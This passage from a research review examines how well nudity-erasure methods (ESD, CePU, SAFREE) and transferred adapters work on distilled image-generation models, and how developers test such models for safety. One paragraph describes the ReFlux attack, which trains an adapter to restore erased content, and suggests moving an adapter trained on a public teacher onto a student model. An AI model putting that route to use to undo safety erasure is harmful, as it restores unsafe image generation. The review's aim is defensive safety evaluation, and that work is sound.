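ESD removed the actor completely but ruined most of the other faces. CePU, the researchers' own method, damaged them less. CePU compares the student's predictions from one step to the next, whereas older methods score how well a model predicts noise. SAFREE, which filters the prompt without changing the weights, did about as well as CePU's medium setting on this target.

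Ziv and Sharif chose settings that removed as much nudity as possible while preserving image quality. Removal may therefore have been weak on students partly because stronger settings would have degraded the images. Patel and colleagues tested only a student, so their results don't show whether a student tolerates less erasure than its teacher.

### Why an adapter can work on a different model

Suppose a layer of the teacher multiplies its input $x$ by the weights $W$. Distillation changes the weights by $D$, and an adapter trained on the teacher adds $\Delta W$. With the adapter loaded, the student's layer computes

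$$(W + D + \Delta W)\,x = (W + D)\,x + \Delta W\,x$$

If a layer receives the same input as in the teacher, the adapter adds the same term, $\Delta W\,x$, to its output. Transfer should therefore work as long as distillation mostly preserves the network's internal features. A transferred eraser also isn't trained on the student's distorted concept direction.

Gandikota and Bau had already shown that other kinds of control can transfer from a teacher to its students. They trained six adapters on SDXL and loaded them, without retraining, onto four models distilled from it. Four of the adapters were sliders that adjust an attribute, such as a person's age, and the other two added a drawing style. The table shows the percentage change in CLIP score that each adapter caused.

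| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour | Crayon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

Averaged over the six adapters, the change was 29.0% on SDXL and between 25.3% and 29.8% on the students. Individual adapters varied more. The smile slider, for example, had about 70% of its original effect on Lightning and 170% on Turbo.

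None of these adapters removed anything, and removal is a stricter test. A smile slider that works at 70% strength is still useful, and the user can turn it up, but an eraser at 70% strength may leave nudity in many images, and turning it up risks damaging the rest of the model's output. This fits the EraseAnything result, where the transferred adapter helped but did not match the erased teacher.

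In example images, adapters trained on students also worked on SDXL, although Gandikota and Bau had trouble training them on the LCM student. Easy transfer could also help attackers. Ziv and Sharif found that ReFlux, an attack that trains an adapter to restore erased content, hardly raised the unsafe rates of few-step models. They suspect it fails on these models for the same reasons that erasure does. If so, attackers might succeed by training the adapter on a public teacher and moving it to the student, so ReFlux's failure is weak evidence that these students resist tampering.

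### Letting the teacher take the first step

A developer could also use the teacher for part of the generation. Gandikota and Bau found that distilled models settle the composition in their first step, while SDXL takes about 30% of its steps to do so. They therefore used SDXL for the first of four steps and a DMD2 student for the other three. The average distance between images for the same prompt rose from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's own 0.337. FID improved from 15.52 to 10.79, and the time stayed at 0.64 seconds per image.

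With an erased teacher in the same role, the composition would come from the safer model. Gandikota and Bau did not try this, and the student could still add nudity in the remaining steps. Both models would also have to stay in memory, and anyone with the student's weights could run the student alone.

### Developers' own tests

A limited search found no developer that publishes separate unsafe rates for a base model and its distilled version in the text of its safety report. Cinder's testing of FLUX.2 comes closest, but Black Forest Labs describes the klein models' results together, so that text doesn't show whether the four-step klein 4B is more or less safe than klein 4B Base.

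Black Forest Labs says it used the testers' findings to fine-tune the models further for safety, then had outsiders test the exact versions it planned to release. The low number of successful attacks on the klein models therefore shows that a developer can make a distilled model fairly safe by testing and correcting it. To show how much safety the students inherited, the company would have to publish the attack success rates for each base and distilled pair, measured before that last round of fine-tuning.
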